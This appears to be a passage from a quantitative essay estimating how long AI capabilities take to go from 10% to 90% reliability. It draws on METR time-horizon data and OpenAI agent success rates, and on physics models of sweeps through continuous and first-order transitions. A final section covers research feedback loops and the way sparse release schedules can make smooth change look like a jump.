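The same conversion applies to METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon. If later models have the same curve, shifted to longer tasks, horizons must grow 10.7-fold, or log₂ 10.7 = 3.4 doublings, before success on a given task length rises from 50% to 80%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, so the rise would take about 14 months. The whole window, from 10% to 90% success, spans 3.3 powers of ten in task length and would take about three and a half years to cross.

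The 14-month figure is very uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for earlier models, which would make it 23 months. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's narrower curve and a four-month doubling time, it would be 8 months. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which give 10 months at the same doubling time.

The horizons of recent models are also poorly known. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 stayed the same, a 20% cut to its 50% horizon would shorten the 14 months to about 12.

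Errors that affect all task lengths equally have less effect on how long the crossing takes than on when it happens. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 moves the date of the crossing by about five months. If the error is the same for short and long tasks, it doesn't change the duration.

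A single kind of task should cross its window sooner than the average over all tasks. A rough estimate from Ruiqi Zhao's model puts the window for one kind of task at 0.84 decades, which would take about 11 months to cross at a four-month doubling time.

Success rates inside a company show more directly how long a window takes to cross. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success follows a logistic curve in time, those seven months cover 24% of the time needed to go from 10% to 90% on the shorter tasks and 29% on the longer ones. The full crossing would then take about 29 months for the shorter tasks and 24 for the longer ones.

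These four numbers also cast doubt on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. If it did, the gap between the log-odds of success in the two groups of tasks would stay constant, but it fell from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October, which suggests that the curve became flatter. With a flatter curve, high reliability arrives later than the 50% horizon suggests. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had to estimate both success and task length, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

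The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds slow progress at high reliability in the same company data. He estimates the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Benchmark extrapolations are 33 times the OpenAI figure. A constant gap of that size would delay a crossing by five doublings, or 20 months, but would not lengthen it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which would lengthen the crossing.

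The rise may have barely begun on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Slow response near a continuous transition

So far the output has depended only on the current value of x, but many systems take time to respond. If the output approaches its new level exponentially with a time constant τ, it takes 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% of the change, even when x jumps instantly. For organisations that adopt a new tool with a time constant of about a year, this takes about 26 months, even if the tool improves instantly.

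Near a continuous transition, the response time itself grows, because a disturbance must die away across a whole correlated patch. If ε is the relative distance to the threshold, the correlation length is proportional to ε^(−ν), and the response time grows as a power z of that length:

τ = τ₀ ε^(−zν).

Tom Kibble considered the consequences for the early universe in 1976, and Wojciech Zurek applied the idea to liquid helium in 1985. Suppose ε shrinks at a steady speed v, so that the time left before the threshold is ε/v. The system can keep up with the sweep while this time is longer than τ. It falls behind when the two are equal:

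ε/v = τ₀ ε^(−zν), so ε = (vτ₀)^(1/(1+zν)).

Within this distance of the threshold, the system is effectively frozen, and it catches up only at a similar distance on the other side. The width of the window is therefore proportional to v^(1/(1+zν)). For the two-dimensional Ising model, ν = 1 and z is about 2.17, so the exponent is about 0.32, and a tenfold faster sweep roughly doubles the width.

System size still sets a width proportional to L^(−1/ν), and the larger of the two widths dominates. At a fixed sweep speed, enlarging the system narrows the window only until the lag sets the width. The frozen correlation length is then shorter than L, and enlarging the system further doesn't narrow the window. For the window to keep narrowing in proportion to L^(−1/ν), the sweep speed must fall in proportion to L^(−(z+1/ν)). In the two-dimensional Ising model, the sweep must be nine times slower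 each time L doubles. An experimenter who sweeps every size at the same speed could mistake the effect of this lag for a minimum width that no increase in size can reduce.

In the fully connected model, the response time is proportional to 1/ε, so the window from the sweep is proportional to √(vτ₀). The window from finite size is proportional to 1/√N. Ignoring constant factors, the sweep window is wider than the finite-size window when ε changes by more than 1/N in a time τ₀. For a thousand agents who revise their opinions once per round, this means a change of more than 0.001 per round.

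Nir Navon and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested the Kibble–Zurek argument in 2015 by cooling a uniform gas of rubidium atoms at different speeds through Bose–Einstein condensation, the transition at which many atoms begin to behave as a single wave. They measured the distance over which the waves stayed in step, which should grow as the cooling time to the power ν/(1+zν). With ν = 2/3 and z = 3/2, this exponent is 1/3, while a simpler theory that ignores fluctuations gives 1/4. The measured value was 0.35 ± 0.04, which agrees well with 1/3 and is two and a half error bars from 1/4. This supports the frozen length used in the derivation, but the experiment did not measure the width of the window directly.

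### Late switching at a first-order transition

At a first-order transition, a system can stay in its old state after the new one has become more favourable. A simple model has one order parameter m and an outside field h:

dm/dt = h + m − m³.

At h = 0 the model has two stable states, m = −1 and m = +1, and by symmetry neither is favoured. For any positive h, the state with positive m is favoured, but the state with negative m remains stable until it disappears at h = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385.

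Suppose m starts in the lower state and h rises by 0.001 per unit of time. After h passes zero, m rises slowly from −1 to about −0.6 over nearly 400 time units. At h ≈ 0.40 it jumps to the upper state, going from 10% to 90% of the jump in only about four time units. A faster sweep makes m jump at a higher h, because the overshoot beyond 0.385 grows with the sweep rate v as v^(2/3).

The equilibrium curve of the same system can be smooth. If m is the average of N noisy units that all influence one another, its equilibrium value changes over a range of h about 2.2/N wide, centred on zero. For N = 100 the width is 0.022, which the sweep crosses in 22 time units. But to follow that curve, the units must jump together from one state to the other, and the typical wait for such a jump grows as e^(N/4). The wait is several hundred time units for N = 20 and more than 10¹¹ for N = 100. At that size,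 noise makes the jump happen earlier in the sweep than it would otherwise, but still only near h = 0.3, far outside the equilibrium window.

So a long delay followed by a fast change is not evidence that the equilibrium curve jumps. Sweeping h back down would reveal the delay, because the system would return to the lower state at a negative h.

Large systems do not always take this long to switch. If units influence only their neighbours, a small droplet of the new state can form and spread. The barrier to forming a droplet doesn't grow with N, and a larger system has more places where one can form.

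### When crossing the window speeds up the sweep

The control parameter may also depend on the output. If AI systems speed up AI research, for example, crossing a threshold in their research ability could make effective compute grow faster. Let x be measured in decades of effective compute, and let f be the share of the change that has happened, a logistic function of x with a width of one decade. Suppose the speed of x rises with f:

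dx/dt = v(1 + g f).

The speed is v before the window and (1 + g)v after it. Integrating from f = 0.1 to f = 0.9, with v = 0.70 decades a year, gives the following times.

| Final speed, relative to the initial speed | Width in x | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 1 decade | 17 months |
| 2 | 1 decade | 12 months |
| 10 | 1 decade | 4 months |
| 100 | 1 decade | 15 days |

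Feedback shortens the crossing without narrowing the window in x. It also makes the later part of the crossing faster than the earlier part. With a tenfold final speed, the rise from 1% to 10% takes about seven months, from 10% to 50% under three, and from 50% to 90% just over one.

Anthropic may already have some feedback of this kind. METR investigated the company's research for eleven weeks in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3.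 A capability window that took 17 months to cross at the old speed would take 9 months at 1.9 times that speed, and between 6 and 13 months over METR's wider range.

Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A moderate speed-up seems likely, but how much of it comes from feedback is uncertain.

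### Fast and discontinuous changes

A change can be fast without being discontinuous, or the reverse. It is fast for observers if it takes less time than they need to notice it and respond. It is discontinuous if the output jumps at a single value of x, with no intermediate values however finely x is varied.

Even growth without limit can be smooth. Suppose x starts growing at 0.70 decades a year and its speed doubles with every decade gained, so that dx/dt = v·2^x. After 12 months x has risen by 0.96 decades, and after 24 months by 5.0. It becomes infinite just before the end of month 25, but does not jump before then. In practice, shortages of chips, power or data would slow the growth first.

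A very sharp threshold can take years to cross. A majority vote among a million people has a window only 0.00128 wide, but if voters' competence p rises by 0.0001 a year, the crossing takes almost 13 years.

Gaps between observations can make a smooth change look like a jump. If a company releases a new model every six months and its training compute grows fivefold a year, successive models are 0.35 decades apart in compute. A window 0.1 decades wide has about a 70% chance of falling entirely between two releases. In that case, the public would see one model without the ability and the next with it. The company could measure the gradual change by training models with intermediate amounts of compute.
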